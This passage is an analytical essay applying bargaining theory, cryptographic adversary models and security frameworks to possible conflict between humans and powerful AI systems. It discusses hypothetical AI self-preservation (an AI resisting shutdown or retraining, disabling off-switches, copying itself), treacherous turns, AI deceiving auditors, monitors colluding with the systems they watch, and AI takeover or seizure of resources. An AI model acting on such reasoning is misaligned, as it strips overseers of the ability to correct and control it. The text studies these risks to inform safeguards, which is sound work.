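The judgment would hardly have deterred officials in 1877 even if they had foreseen it. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, $105 million in 1980 was worth about $700,000 in 1877, or roughly 4 per cent of the value of the land. The Sioux also got their hearing only because the United States allowed its own courts to hear claims against it. A weaker party that hopes for a late judgment must assume that the stronger party will keep such courts and obey them.

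### Why Goldstein expects commitment problems with AI

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's reasoning to AI systems that can reason strategically, are about as powerful as humans, and have goals that conflict with ours. He expects their power to grow in ways that make agreements difficult.

Goldstein gives three reasons why AI systems may quickly become more capable. Developers can improve them by using more data and computing power, and have a financial incentive to do so. Some abilities have appeared suddenly as systems grew. AI systems may also help design better ones, which could speed up progress further. He worries most about sudden jumps, because rational parties may be able to adjust their bargain when power changes smoothly.

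Some bargains would change the balance of power. If humans let an AI system improve itself a little, it becomes a little stronger and can ask for more. If the system accepts an off-switch, it becomes weaker and may have to accept worse terms later. Finland faced a similar problem in 1939, when the Soviet Union demanded islands in the Gulf of Finland and giving them up would have made later demands harder to resist.

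Goldstein also expects humans and AI systems to disagree about who would win a war between them, because nobody has fought such a war before and test scores don't translate into a chance of victory. An AI system might have an unusual mixture of strengths and weaknesses. It could be immune to biological weapons but dependent on a few data centres. Humans may also be overconfident because they can't imagine AI systems as anything but obedient tools.

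Suppose a war would destroy 20 per cent of the resources in dispute, and each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects to get 56 per cent of the original total by fighting. Those shares add up to 112 per cent, so no division can give both sides as much as they expect from fighting.

Telling the other side the truth may not help. Before Russia and Japan went to war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff thought his country had an even chance if it attacked immediately. Fearon explains that the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan's claims about the quality of its forces. Revealing Japan's plan would have made it less likely to work. An AI system that proved its strength by revealing a flaw in a power grid's defences would face the same difficulty, because humans could then repair the flaw.

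A third problem is that a war between humans and AI systems could be harder to limit than a war between humans. Human enemies have often held back at obvious boundaries, such as a coastline or the line between conventional and nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They work best when each side has something similar to protect. But AI systems may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, and their data centres may be inside human cities.

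In Goldstein's example, each side gets 0.4 if both limit the war and 0.1 if neither does. If only one side shows restraint, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each should therefore show restraint only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Fearon thinks two states could easily solve this by talking, if coordination were their only problem. That is a good reply for governments with embassies and a long history of negotiation, but it is less reassuring if the parties don't trust each other's messages or have little in common to use as a limit.

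Goldstein leaves open what political institutions AI systems should have, whether existing countries could include them as citizens, and how an AI state might come about. He also sets aside systems far stronger than humans, which would have little reason to bargain because they would lose almost nothing by fighting. His analysis therefore covers only the period when each side can still seriously hurt the other. But if he is right about power shifts, that period may be short, and any agreement made during it would have to hold after it ended.

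### Slowing the shift

Goldstein suggests limiting how quickly AI systems become more capable and preventing them from improving one another. In the three-period example, suppose the declining country's chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to 30 and then to 10, instead of dropping straight to 10. War in the second period is then worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it. The rising country can offer 0.9 in the first period and 0.5 in the second, which adds up to the 1.4 the declining country could get by fighting immediately, so neither country has a reason to attack.

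Slowing the shift prevents the war, but the declining country still ends up with nothing. In the third period, war is worth 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to it, so the rising country need not offer it anything. A permanent cap on the shift would be better for an agreement on mutual preservation. If the declining country's chance of winning never fell below 25 per cent, it could demand 0.4 for the last two periods together, and a peaceful deal would be possible even if the fall to 25 per cent happened at once.

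A rising party may have reason to accept slower growth or a cap, since either would make others less likely to attack it. But both remedies work only if the party does not become able to grow secretly or suddenly. An AI system that could improve itself on hidden chips might appear to respect a cap until it no longer needed to. A limit on computing power would also fail if the system found a way to become much more capable with the computing power it already had.

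### Handing over guarantees early

The rising party could also hand over some of its strength before it becomes dominant. Fearon notes a similar practice in classical European diplomacy, where a state that gained territory was expected to let its rivals make gains too, which reduced their incentive to attack it. In the example, the rising country could hand over enough weapons or territory to keep the declining country's later chance of victory at 25 per cent.

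The rising country could instead transfer an extra 0.3 from its savings at the start. Peace would then be worth 1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 1.4 to the declining country, the same as an immediate war. The declining country would receive this money before it needed to trust anyone, but it would have to be able to keep it. The US government took the Black Hills from the Sioux even though they were living on the land and had a treaty guaranteeing it.

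An AI system might similarly agree to leave power stations and chip factories under human control. This assumes that it will not become able to seize them, replace them or manage without them. Humans would have to judge this years in advance, when they might not know what the system would later need.

The guarantee also has to be affordable. Powell points out that a state may prefer to fight if maintaining a deterrent forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat. Suppose weapons keep the declining country's chance at 25 per cent but cost it 0.1 to maintain in each of the last two periods. If the rising country concedes no more than it has to, peace is worth only 1 + 0.4 − 0.2 = 1.2 to the declining country, which would rather fight now.

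Goldstein also considers guarantees that humans could give AI systems. He suggests setting aside a territory for them, perhaps in Antarctica, so that both sides would have a border to recognise and defend. This might help limit a war, but it would give the AI systems a base from which to grow stronger. It would protect humans only if the systems could not become strong enough there to overcome everyone else.

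### Binding the rising party while it is weak

Another approach is to arrange a penalty for later betrayal while the rising party still has little choice. In the example, the declining country needs 0.4 from the last two periods to make peace worthwhile, but the rising country could get away with giving it 0.1. The rising country would therefore gain 0.3 by breaking a promise to give 0.4. An outside power could make the promise credible if it were certain to respond to a breach by taking at least 0.3 from the rising country.

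Small countries can sometimes rely on a larger ally to enforce an agreement. An agreement between humanity and a dominant AI system would have no obvious outside enforcer, unless other AI systems were strong enough and willing to help. Relying on them assumes that the dominant system will not learn to defeat them or win them over.

Goldstein also suggests that developers could help prevent AI systems from combining against humans by building them with very different architectures, and that governments could help by giving them a strong identity as members of existing countries. He borrows an example from Schelling, in which one man with six bullets holds off a mob of twenty because its members can't coordinate. This protection would disappear if the systems learned to negotiate and act together despite their differences.

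An off-switch doesn't need an outside power to enforce it, but it works only while the AI system can't disable it, copy itself elsewhere or manipulate the people who control it. Tests on a weak system can't show that the switch will keep working, because they can't rule out a treacherous turn, in which the system cooperates while it is weak and resists once it is strong enough to succeed.

The timing matters because an already powerful AI system would have to give up power to accept the switch. Humans could offer it something in return, but the commitment problem would then shift to them, because they would need to persuade the system that they wouldn't use the switch to take back what they gave.

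## How to state what an adversary can do

Whether an off-switch or a cap on growth will protect the weaker side depends on what the stronger side turns out to be able to do. Computer security researchers face the same problem when they design a system, so they write an adversary model, which states explicitly what they assume an attacker can and cannot do. They claim only that the system is safe from attackers who fit the model.

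Suppose two people encrypt their messages with a strong cipher. Someone who copies everything they send over the network will learn when they wrote and roughly how much, but not what they said. Someone who hides a camera above one of their keyboards will read whatever is typed on it. The cipher is the same in both cases, so whether the messages are secure depends on the attacker. An adversary model therefore has to specify what the attacker can see, which machines and people it controls, how much computing it can do and how long it has.

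If the model of the adversary is wrong, even a flawless proof protects nobody. But people who have written down their assumptions can check them and, after a failure, work out which one was wrong.

### Three kinds of dishonest party

Cryptographers have studied how people who distrust each other can calculate something together, such as the winner of an auction, without revealing their secrets. Aumann and Lindell (2007), in *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, describe the two kinds of dishonest participant that researchers usually considered, and add one that lies between them:

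- A semi-honest party follows all the instructions but studies the messages it receives to learn the others' secrets.
- A covert party is willing to cheat, but not if the others are likely to catch it.
- A malicious party may do anything, whether or not anyone notices.

A government is semi-honest if it obeys a limit on missiles but uses its inspection visits to study the other side's factories. It threatens the other side's secrets but not the limit, so the remedy is to restrict what its inspectors learn. The Soviet Union behaved like a covert party when it signed the Biological Weapons Convention and hid its laboratories. A party that is ready to commit a decisive violation can be malicious without fearing punishment, because nobody will be able to respond.

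In these proofs, a malicious party can break any rule, but researchers usually assume that it can't do enough computing to break the encryption. They compare the real procedure with an imaginary one in which everyone gives their information to a trustworthy outsider, who announces the result. The real procedure is secure if a malicious party can do no more harm in it than in the imaginary one. It could still lie to the outsider about its own information, so even a secure procedure for counting missiles would only add up whatever numbers the governments entered.

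When Aumann and Lindell wrote their paper, procedures that could withstand malicious parties existed but were mostly too slow to use. They proposed a weaker guarantee, that if a party tries to cheat, the others will catch it with a probability of at least ε, the "deterrence factor". In their procedure for two parties, one prepares a scrambled version of the calculation and the other runs it. The first could cheat by scrambling a different calculation, so it has to send two copies. The second party opens one at random to check it and runs the other. If the first party has tampered with one copy, it has a 50 per cent chance of being caught. With ten copies, nine of which the second party opens, the chance rises to 90 per cent.

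In the compliance condition, ε is the detection probability *p*. If ε is 0.5, the penalty for cheating must be at least twice the gain. If ε is 0.9, the penalty need only be about 11 per cent larger than the gain. A party that cheats anyway may succeed, and in the weaker versions of the guarantee it may learn the others' secrets even if they catch it. In the strictest version, a party caught cheating learns nothing. Arms inspectors similarly aim to find a violation early enough to deny the violator any benefit.

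Aumann and Lindell first considered defining a covert party as one whose messages nobody could tell apart from an honest party's. They rejected this partly because a test that distinguishes the two might exist without the honest parties knowing about it. If the honest parties chose a test in advance, the cheat could learn it and evade it. Aumann and Lindell therefore require the procedure itself to catch cheats. It must also almost never accuse an honest party, because otherwise a cheat could blame a fault in the procedure. Treaty inspectors rarely have evidence this clear. Soviet officials, for example, were able to blame contaminated meat for the anthrax deaths in Sverdlovsk.

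The original procedure also left the victim unable to prove to anyone else that the other party had cheated. *Public Verifiability in the Covert Model (Almost) for Free* (2015) says this rules out many practical uses. In 2012, two other cryptographers, Asharov and Orlandi, found a way for the victim to produce a proof that any outsider could check. The Reagan administration had no such proof when it accused the Soviet Union of using chemical weapons.

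Aumann and Lindell think the covert model fits much of business, politics and diplomacy, because companies and governments can't risk the embarrassment of being caught. This is plausible for a government that needs allies, but whether the model fits depends on the government's situation as well as its character. If the Soviet leaders had had nothing to lose from discovery, they might have built their laboratories openly, with the same aims. A framework designed for covert parties stops working when a party has little left to lose from being caught.

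### How many traitors a group can tolerate

When several parties watch an adversary together, some of them may secretly be working for it. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many such traitors a group can tolerate. The paper is about computers with faulty parts that send conflicting information to different places, but it describes the problem in terms of generals camped around a city. The generals communicate by messenger, and the loyal ones must all follow the same plan even if the traitors lie. With ordinary messages, a group that contains *f* traitors needs at least 3*f* + 1 generals.

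The smallest case has a commander and two lieutenants, Anna and Boris. The loyal lieutenants must do the same thing as each other, and if the commander is loyal, they must obey him. Consider two situations:

1. The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Boris is a traitor and tells Anna that he received an order to retreat.
2. The commander is a traitor. He orders Anna to attack and Boris to retreat. Boris is loyal and truthfully tells Anna that he received an order to retreat.

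Anna hears the same messages in both situations. She has to attack in the first, because the commander is loyal, so she will also attack in the second. By the same reasoning, Boris must retreat whenever the commander tells him to, even if Anna reports a different order. So in the second situation Anna attacks and Boris retreats, although both are loyal.

Adding a third lieutenant, Clara, solves the problem. If the commander is loyal and one lieutenant lies, each loyal lieutenant gets the right order from the commander and from the other loyal lieutenant, so two of his or her three reports are correct. If the commander is the traitor, all three lieutenants are loyal and tell each other what he ordered, so they have the same three reports and will make the same decision if they use the same rule.

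Larger groups face the same limit. If six generals could cope with two traitors, three generals could cope with one traitor by each playing the parts of two of the six, and we know they can't. Seven governments that share inspection reports can tolerate two liars, and ten can tolerate three. The same limit applies when the generals only need to agree roughly, for example on a time of attack to within ten minutes.

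If the generals sign their messages, and nobody can forge a loyal general's signature or alter a signed message without the others noticing, the loyal generals can agree on what to do however many traitors there are. In the second situation, Anna can show Boris her signed order to attack, and he can show her his signed order to retreat. Both then know that the commander is a traitor, and they can follow a rule they agreed in advance, such as retreating whenever the orders conflict.

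This result also assumes that every message arrives, that the recipient knows who sent it, and that the generals notice when an expected message is missing. An adversary that steals a loyal general's seal can defeat the arrangement. Agreement doesn't guarantee a good decision. If the generals vote on whether to attack and most of them are traitors, the loyal ones will all carry out the traitors' plan.

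To apply the limit to a treaty, we have to count everyone the adversary controls, including people who don't know they are controlled. If an AI system secretly wrote the reports of four out of ten monitoring agencies, the other six could no longer be sure of reaching the same conclusion, even if none of the ten had a disloyal employee.

### An attacker with half the computing power

Counting traitors doesn't work if one party can pretend to be many, and on the internet anyone can open a thousand accounts. In 2008 Satoshi Nakamoto, the pseudonymous inventor of Bitcoin, avoided this problem by making influence depend on computing power rather than the number of accounts. Computers compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, and everyone accepts the longest version. To cancel a payment, an attacker has to build a rival version in secret and make it longer than the honest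 one.

Let *q* be the attacker's share of the total computing power, which is also its chance of producing the next block. Let *r* be its chance of ever catching up from one block behind. With probability *q* it catches up immediately. Otherwise it falls two blocks behind and has to make up a block twice, which it does with probability *r*². So

*r* = *q* + (1 − *q*)*r*²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and *q*/(1 − *q*), and the smaller one is correct. An attacker that is *z* blocks behind has to make up a block *z* times, so if *q* is less than half, its chance of catching up is

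(*q*/(1 − *q*))^*z*

| Attacker's share | Chance of catching up from 6 blocks behind | Lead needed to keep that chance below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | About 1 in 500,000 | 3 blocks |
| 30% | 0.6% | 6 blocks |
| 40% | 9% | 12 blocks |
| 45% | 30% | 23 blocks |
| 49% | 79% | 116 blocks |
| 50% | Certain | No lead is enough |

A seller worried about an attacker with 40 per cent of the computing power can wait for a longer lead before handing over the goods. Once the attacker has half, waiting doesn't help, because the attacker will eventually catch up from any distance.

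The formula assumes that we know how far behind the attacker is. A shopkeeper who has waited for six blocks doesn't know how many the attacker has already built in secret, so the real danger is greater than the table shows. The model also assumes that the attacker's share stays the same. A party that could secretly add computers might look too small to be a threat until it attacked.

### RAND's scale of attackers

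A formula can't describe what most real attackers can do. RAND (2024) consulted experts on how to prevent the theft of AI model weights, and sorted attacks into five levels by the resources behind them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) uses the same scale for the theft of research ideas.

| Level | People | Time | Budget up to | Typical attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
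| 1 | One, with limited expertise | Several days | $1,000 | Hobbyist |
| 2 | One capable professional | Several weeks | $10,000 | Professional hacker |
| 3 | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Criminal syndicate, or a dishonest employee with fewer resources but more access |
| 4 | 100 specialists | A year | $10 million | Intelligence agency on an ordinary operation |
| 5 | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation |

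RAND lists the security measures that a company would need for each level. In 2024, it thought nobody could yet achieve the measures for level 5. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) have since proposed a standard for achieving level 5. Their worst case is still an operation by the world's most capable institutions. The experts RAND consulted disagreed widely about the top levels. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a level 5 attack.

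RAND estimates the chance that a single operation succeeds, but the most capable states can carry out more than 100 level 4 operations a year. If a state aimed 20 of them at one company, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 64 per cent.

Even level 5 does not describe every powerful adversary. RAND mostly assumes the attacker is a foreign state working in secret, and warns that a company would find it much harder to resist a government that uses its powers at home. Such a government might order the company to hand over the weights.

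The scale also measures an adversary's workforce by the number of people in it. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) describes a criminal with limited technical skills who used an AI coding agent to extort money from 17 organisations in a month in early 2025. The agent scanned thousands of network entry points, stole passwords and wrote the ransom notes. By headcount and skill, the criminal belonged on level 1 or 2. An AI system that could run ten thousand copies of itself would have no obvious place on the scale.

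An AI system that a company is trying to protect may also help an attacker. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a company's coding assistant might show secret research to employees who aren't allowed to see it. Someone could also tamper with a model's training data so that the model later leaks secrets when triggered. An AI system that tries to escape on its own initiative is neither an outside attacker nor an ordinary dishonest employee.

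Finally, the scale ranks attackers by their ability to break in, not to withstand a response. This is reasonable for theft, because the company can't make the weights secret again once someone has copied them. A treaty relies on punishment as well as prevention, so its designers also need to know what the adversary would lose if punished.

### What four frameworks assume

Each of the following frameworks makes six assumptions about the adversary, though the details differ. The adversary is a state in the first two, a company in the third and an AI system in the fourth.

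| Assumption | Inspected arms treaty | Mutual sabotage between states | Audited AI developers | Legal rights for AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded hidden capacity | It can't hide enough weapons to win a war | It can't hide a whole AI project | It can't build a dangerous model without the auditor knowing | It can't secretly build up copies, money or computing power |
| Attribution | Inspectors can trace weapons or material to it | Rivals can tell whose project it is | Investigators can trace harm to its model | Courts can tell which system acted, even through copies or hired people |
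| A penalty that hurts | It needs trade, aid or the treaty itself | It would find the project slow and expensive to rebuild | It fears fines, lawsuits or losing customers | It values its property or needs to trade with humans |
| A response faster than the violation | Others can stop it before it finishes the weapons | Saboteurs can act before the project succeeds | Someone can stop the model before it does serious harm | The harm is small enough for a court to deal with afterwards |
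| Uncaptured enforcers | Other governments are willing to act against it | Rivals can rely on their own spies and hackers | Auditors and regulators don't depend on it | Judges, police and electricity suppliers can act against it |
| Independent checks | It can't deceive inspectors, satellites and defectors all at once | It can't mislead all its rivals' sources | It can't mislead its own safety team, the auditor and the regulator together | It can't use one trick on all its monitors |

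The inspected treaty depends most heavily on the first assumption. Iraq and the Soviet Union each hid a large weapons programme for years. Other countries survived these violations because neither was decisive, but the treaties had done little to ensure this.

Mutual sabotage depends most on speed. If a hidden site with 10,000 H100 chips can finish a dangerous training run in three days, rivals have only three days to find the site, decide what to do and disable it.

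A company is a relatively weak adversary. It has known offices, bank accounts that a court can freeze and employees who may talk to journalists. In a separate study of how industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care enforce security rules, RAND says a working system needs capable, well-led institutions, clear requirements, compliance checks and a means of enforcement. The White House accord lacks formal enforcement, but a government could add it, and most companies would have reason to fear it. However, audits that work on a company may not work on its AI models if a model begins to deceive both the auditor and the company.

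Legal rights for AI systems require the strongest assumption about the penalty. A court can take away an AI system's property or stop people from trading with it only while the system can't seize back what it lost.

A framework can sometimes make up for a weak assumption with a stronger one. Early detection, for example, can compensate for slow enforcers.

### When one ability defeats several checks

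Inspections follow the same arithmetic as the example of the legislator, judge and investigator who might each favour an AI system. Three checks that each miss 10 per cent of violations together miss only 0.1 per cent if they fail independently, but 10 per cent if an adversary can use the same ability to evade all three.

Most cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 2 per cent chance that the adversary has an ability that defeats every check, and that otherwise each check independently misses 10 per cent of violations. Three checks together will then miss about 2.1 per cent of violations. Adding five more would reduce this only to about 2 per cent, because an adversary with that ability would defeat the extra checks too.

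RAND recommends two independent layers of security against level 3 attackers, four against level 4 and eight against level 5. If each layer let through 10 per cent of attacks, eight truly independent layers would let through one in a hundred million. That figure is not credible for a real system, because the same buyer equips all eight layers, and they may also share a supplier, an administrator or a piece of software.

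Inspectors of an AI agreement might use power meters, network taps and signed records from chips. These measure different things, but if all the readings go to one computer, a party that can tamper with that computer defeats all three. A whistleblower inside the data centre would still be a useful check. A party that was very good at persuasion might deceive interviewers and keep potential whistleblowers loyal, but the meters would still work. Designers should therefore list the abilities an adversary might have and ask how many checks each would defeat. Rost argues that safeguards weaken together when overseers can't follow what a far more capable institution is doing, which is an example of the same problem.

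Using inspectors from rival countries, or AI monitors built by different companies, makes it less likely that one ability will defeat them all. But designers can't test for an ability that nobody has thought of. RAND assumes that capable states already have methods of attack that outside experts don't know about.

### Is the argument true by definition?

The claim that rules can't restrain a "sufficiently powerful" adversary acting in bad faith may seem empty. If "sufficiently powerful" just means powerful enough to defeat the rules, the claim is true by definition, and we learn nothing from it about any real government or AI system.

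A description of an adversary should state its power without mentioning whether the framework fails. Otherwise, the claim that the framework fails against that adversary could be true by definition. "A third of the generals are traitors" meets this requirement. It took a proof to show that no exchange of ordinary messages could cope with that many traitors, and the claim that a third is too many is false if the generals have unforgeable signatures.

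We can make similar claims about treaties, such as "a state that can hide 10,000 H100s for a week can break a limit of 10²⁴ operations without being caught." This might be false because satellites could detect the cooling equipment or an engineer could defect. No one can prove a theorem about satellites and engineers, so such claims will always be less certain than Lamport, Shostak and Pease's. But negotiators can use them to decide what to investigate, and people who disagree with them can say why.

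The objection is partly right. For any framework, we can almost trivially imagine an adversary strong enough to defeat it, but this doesn't show that such an adversary exists or ever will. A critic who argues that a particular framework is unsafe has to say which capability would defeat it and give some evidence that a real party has that capability or could soon acquire it.

### Overseers with the same technology

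The other objection is that progress in technology helps inspectors as well as cheats. An AI system that is good at finding flaws in software can help a company repair them. If both sides improve equally, it may not matter how powerful the adversary becomes in absolute terms.

In Nakamoto's model, an attacker's chance of catching up from a given number of blocks behind depends on its share of the total computing power. An attacker with 40 per cent has a 9 per cent chance of catching up from six blocks behind, whether everyone is using old laptops or the latest chips. That chance falls if honest users increase their computing power faster than the attacker does.

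But some thresholds don't depend on a ratio. If one of three generals is a traitor, the two loyal ones can't reliably agree on a plan, however clever they are, unless they can sign their messages or add another loyal general. The amount of plutonium needed for a bomb also stays the same when inspectors buy better instruments. And if developers learn to train dangerous AI systems with fewer chips, a hidden site that was once too small to train one may become large enough, even though inspectors are as good at finding such sites as before.

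Overseers may also fall behind even if AI speeds up both sides' technical work equally. Suppose that a violation takes ten days and the response takes five, one to analyse the evidence and four for officials to agree what to do. If AI makes everything except the officials' decision ten times faster, the violation takes one day and the response takes 4.1 days. Governments could authorise an automatic response, but they would then risk attacking someone over a false alarm.

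Overseers also have to trust the technology. If a government monitors an AI system with another copy of the same model, the monitor may have the same blind spots or cooperate with the system it is supposed to watch. This problem may get worse as the model becomes more capable. A weaker monitor of a different design might sometimes be more useful.

Some tools help the defender much more than the attacker. Checking a digital signature takes a fraction of a second, but a computer that tried a billion billion keys a second would need about 11 trillion years to try every 128-bit key. An adversary with a thousand times as much computing power would still need 11 billion years. The defender can therefore withstand a vastly stronger adversary, as long as guessing the key is the only way to forge a signature. The adversary might find another way through a mathematical discovery or by bribing the person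 who keeps the key.

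## Why a party too strong to punish might still hold back

A party that nobody can punish might still leave weaker parties alone if it profits from what they produce. Economists have used this idea to explain why some dictators don't take everything their subjects own, and it may also apply to AI.

In *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines an AI system far more capable than any human that gives no weight to human welfare. Its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, which requires zinc that humans own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. Thompson removes the humans' protections one at a time and finds that the system may still do better by not stealing everything.

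### When humans can still punish

At first the humans are strong enough to punish theft, perhaps by fining the system or limiting its electricity. The system decides whether to steal, and the humans then decide whether to respond. Suppose a theft leaves the humans 10 units worse off if they ignore it, but only 6 units worse off if they recover the zinc and punish the system. They will punish it, and since the system can foresee this, it buys its zinc. If punishing the system would leave them 15 units worse off, they will ignore the theft, so the system steals.

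Thompson points out that humans might sensibly tolerate some theft, just as societies tolerate some crime because stopping all of it would cost too much. But the system could then steal a little at a time. Ten thefts would take 100 from the humans in total, but each would be too small to justify a punishment that cost them 15. To prevent this, the humans would have to commit to punishing even small thefts.

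### Leaving for a rival

Now suppose the system is too strong to punish, but equally strong systems control the neighbouring areas. If it takes everything, some of the humans will move to those areas and produce their zinc there. It would gain a lot once and much less afterwards, so it may do better to take a little and keep its producers. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

The humans are protected only if they can expect better treatment elsewhere. Thompson assumes that a rival would take less, for example because it needs less zinc or is more benevolent. The local system must also let them leave. East Germany built the Berlin Wall in 1961 to stop its citizens leaving, and a system far stronger than its subjects could probably seal a border more effectively. The rivals might also agree to turn refugees away.

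### Taxing instead of seizing

If the humans have nowhere to go, the system can take whatever it likes, but people who have just lost everything have little reason to produce more. Thompson draws on the economist Mancur Olson, whose 1993 work suggests that a dominant ruler has an "encompassing interest" in its subjects' output because its wealth depends on that output. The system might therefore tax the humans, leaving them enough to make continued work worthwhile.

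To see when it would, let

- *S* be what the system gains by seizing everything once (a gain here, not the penalty that *S* stood for in the compliance condition),
- *s* be what it gets in each later period after a seizure,
- *T* be what it gets in each period if it only taxes, and
- δ be, as before, the weight it gives to the next period.

Taxing forever is worth *T* + δ*T* + δ²*T* and so on, which adds up to *T*/(1 − δ). Seizing everything is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ). The system therefore taxes when

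*T*/(1 − δ) ≥ *S* + δ*s*/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives *T* ≥ *S* − δ*S* + δ*s*, which we can rearrange as

δ(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

Suppose that seizing everything yields 100 and taxing yields 40 per period. How patient the system must be to prefer taxing depends on what it would get after a seizure.

| Yield per period after a seizure (*s*) | Smallest δ at which it taxes |
|---|---|
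| 10 | 0.67 |
| 25 | 0.80 |
| 35 | 0.92 |
| 40 or more | No patience is enough |

Thompson assumes that *T* is larger than *s*. This is reasonable while the system depends on human miners, who will produce more if they can keep some of their output. But *s* would rise as the system became able to do the miners' work itself. If its robots could run the mines after a seizure and produce 35 per period, only a very patient system would hold back, and if they could produce 40, no system would gain by holding back, however patient it was.

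Thompson expects AI systems to be patient because they can make backups of themselves and have no natural lifespan. But a system might expect a newer one to replace it. If its δ would otherwise be 0.95, a 20 per cent chance of being replaced each period lowers it to 0.76. A δ of 0.76 is enough for restraint when *s* is 10 but not when *s* is 35.

Thompson suggests that the system might even limit its own power by fixing its tax rate in advance. Rulers have sometimes done this because people invest more when they expect to keep the proceeds. But extra output also makes seizure more tempting, and nobody could make the system keep to the rate it promised. Suppose the humans produce 100 and the system takes 40. If it promised to take only 30 per cent, they might produce 200 and it would collect 60. It could then seize 200 instead of 100, and with *s* still at 10, the patience it needs to hold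 back rises from 0.67 to 0.74.

Even when restraint benefits the stronger party, the outcome may be bad for humans, who get nothing in return for these taxes. Thompson applies the same reasoning to slavery. A patient slave-owner would give slaves food, education and healthcare if this increased what the owner could extract from them over time. He thinks this incentive would protect them from gratuitous cruelty. The owner could still treat them cruelly to make them work harder, and anyone too old or ill to work would have no protection. Humans under such a system would already have lost much of what an agreement on mutual preservation is supposed to give them.

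### Paying in advance

The system might have only one chance to deal with the humans, perhaps because several systems are competing for the same zinc and none can count on controlling it for long. It would then have no future taxes to protect. Thompson models this situation by adapting Peter Leeson's 2007 model of banditry in west central Africa shortly before colonial rule. In his version, the humans produce only what they need for themselves, so there is almost nothing to steal. If the system wants more, it has to pay in advance and wait for them to produce it.

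Let *E* be the value of this trade to the system, *I* the value of ignoring the humans and doing something else, and β the weight the system gives to value it receives later, when the zinc arrives. The system provides its side of the trade first if β*E* ≥ *I*. If the trade is worth 10 and ignoring the humans is worth 6, β must be at least 0.6. The humans deliver what they promised because otherwise the system will take whatever they have left.

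In Thompson's own model, a patient system pays the humans the full price, which is the best outcome they can get, although he describes them as worse off here than under taxation. They do so well because the system never forces them to work. A system strong enough to enslave people could threaten anyone who stopped producing, and the humans would lose their only means of bargaining. Much of what an AI system might want also exists already. Zinc ore is in the ground whether or not humans mine it, so a system with its own mining robots would have no reason to pay them for it.

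Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if humans have no credible way to punish the system, they can't leave, and the system is impatient. But under his condition for taxing, patience offers no protection once *s* is at least as large as *T*. Even a perfectly patient system would then seize everything, because it could do as well afterwards without the humans' cooperation.

He also considers a self-sufficient system that has no interest in what humans own but harms them as a side effect, for example by polluting. He suggests that humans might pay it to stop, and that the greater the harm, the harder they would try to find a way to pay. But if the system already had everything it wanted, humans would have nothing to offer it, however much they wanted to pay.

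### Making peace worth more than victory

Salib and Goldstein consider an earlier stage, when AI systems are about as powerful as humans. They illustrate the prisoner's dilemma between the two sides with these payoffs.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, humans 0 |
| AI leaves humans alone | AI 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If the other side is peaceful, attacking gives 5,000 instead of 3,000. If the other side attacks, fighting back gives 1,000 instead of nothing. Each side therefore attacks, and both end up with 1,000 when they could have had 3,000.

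For humans, "attacking" includes shutting down or retraining an AI system, and Salib and Goldstein think present law encourages it. An AI system is its developer's property. If its goals overlap by only 40 per cent with the developer's, the developer would rather replace it with one whose goals overlap by 80 per cent. Police and courts would support the developer if the system resisted, so the system has a reason to disable anyone who might intervene, as well as the developer. Threatening it with further punishment would achieve little, because it already expects humans to shut it down.

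Giving AI systems a right not to be deleted would be a simple remedy, but Salib and Goldstein think it would be fragile, because humans would lose whatever the AI gained. The AI would obey only if its payoff exceeded the 1,000 it could get by fighting. Humans would need to keep more than 3,000 from controlling it. Otherwise they would do better to leave it alone, and it could then attack them by surprise. Both conditions can hold if there is 5,000 to divide, but not if there is 3,999. Humans might also revoke the right later.

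Salib and Goldstein therefore prefer rights from which both sides can gain. If an AI system could make enforceable contracts, it might develop a vaccine in return for computing time. It would need property rights to keep what it earned. It would also need the right to sue anyone who damaged it, because otherwise humans could threaten it into accepting their terms. Insecure property can also hurt the people who trade with its owner. In Portugal, the Inquisition confiscated the wealth of merchants it imprisoned. Foreigners who had lent them money could not recover it, so they became reluctant to do business with Portuguese merchants.

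In the example, each trade is worth 3 to each side, so after 1,667 trades each has gained more than the 5,000 it could win by a surprise attack. This calculation ignores discounting. Salib and Goldstein say discounting would generally just increase the number of trades required, but that is true only if the parties are patient enough. With a discount factor of δ from one trade to the next, an endless series of trades is worth 3/(1 − δ), which is more than 5,000 only if δ is above 0.9994. If δ is 0.999, the series is worth only 3,000.

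This condition is easier to meet the more often they trade. A δ of 0.9994 per trade equals about 0.80 per year if they trade every day, and about 0.97 if they trade once a week. Larger trades would also help, and the 5,000 and 3 used here are only illustrative.

In the model, the attacker's total payoff is 5,000 even if it attacks after years of profitable trade. A real attacker could keep what it had already earned, so only the value of future trade would restrain it. A long history of peaceful trade would offer little protection if the AI was about to stop needing human goods and labour.

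Even when trade is worth more than victory, each side needs some confidence that the other will trade. Suppose future trade is worth 6,000. A side that trades gets 6,000 if the other trades too, and nothing if the other attacks. A side that attacks gets 5,000 if the other trades, and 1,000 if the other attacks too. Trading is therefore better only if the chance that the other side will trade seems higher than 50 per cent. If future trade is worth 14,000, that threshold falls to 10 per cent. Salib and Goldstein would grant AI systems the rights early, before they become dangerous, partly to convince them that humans intend to cooperate.

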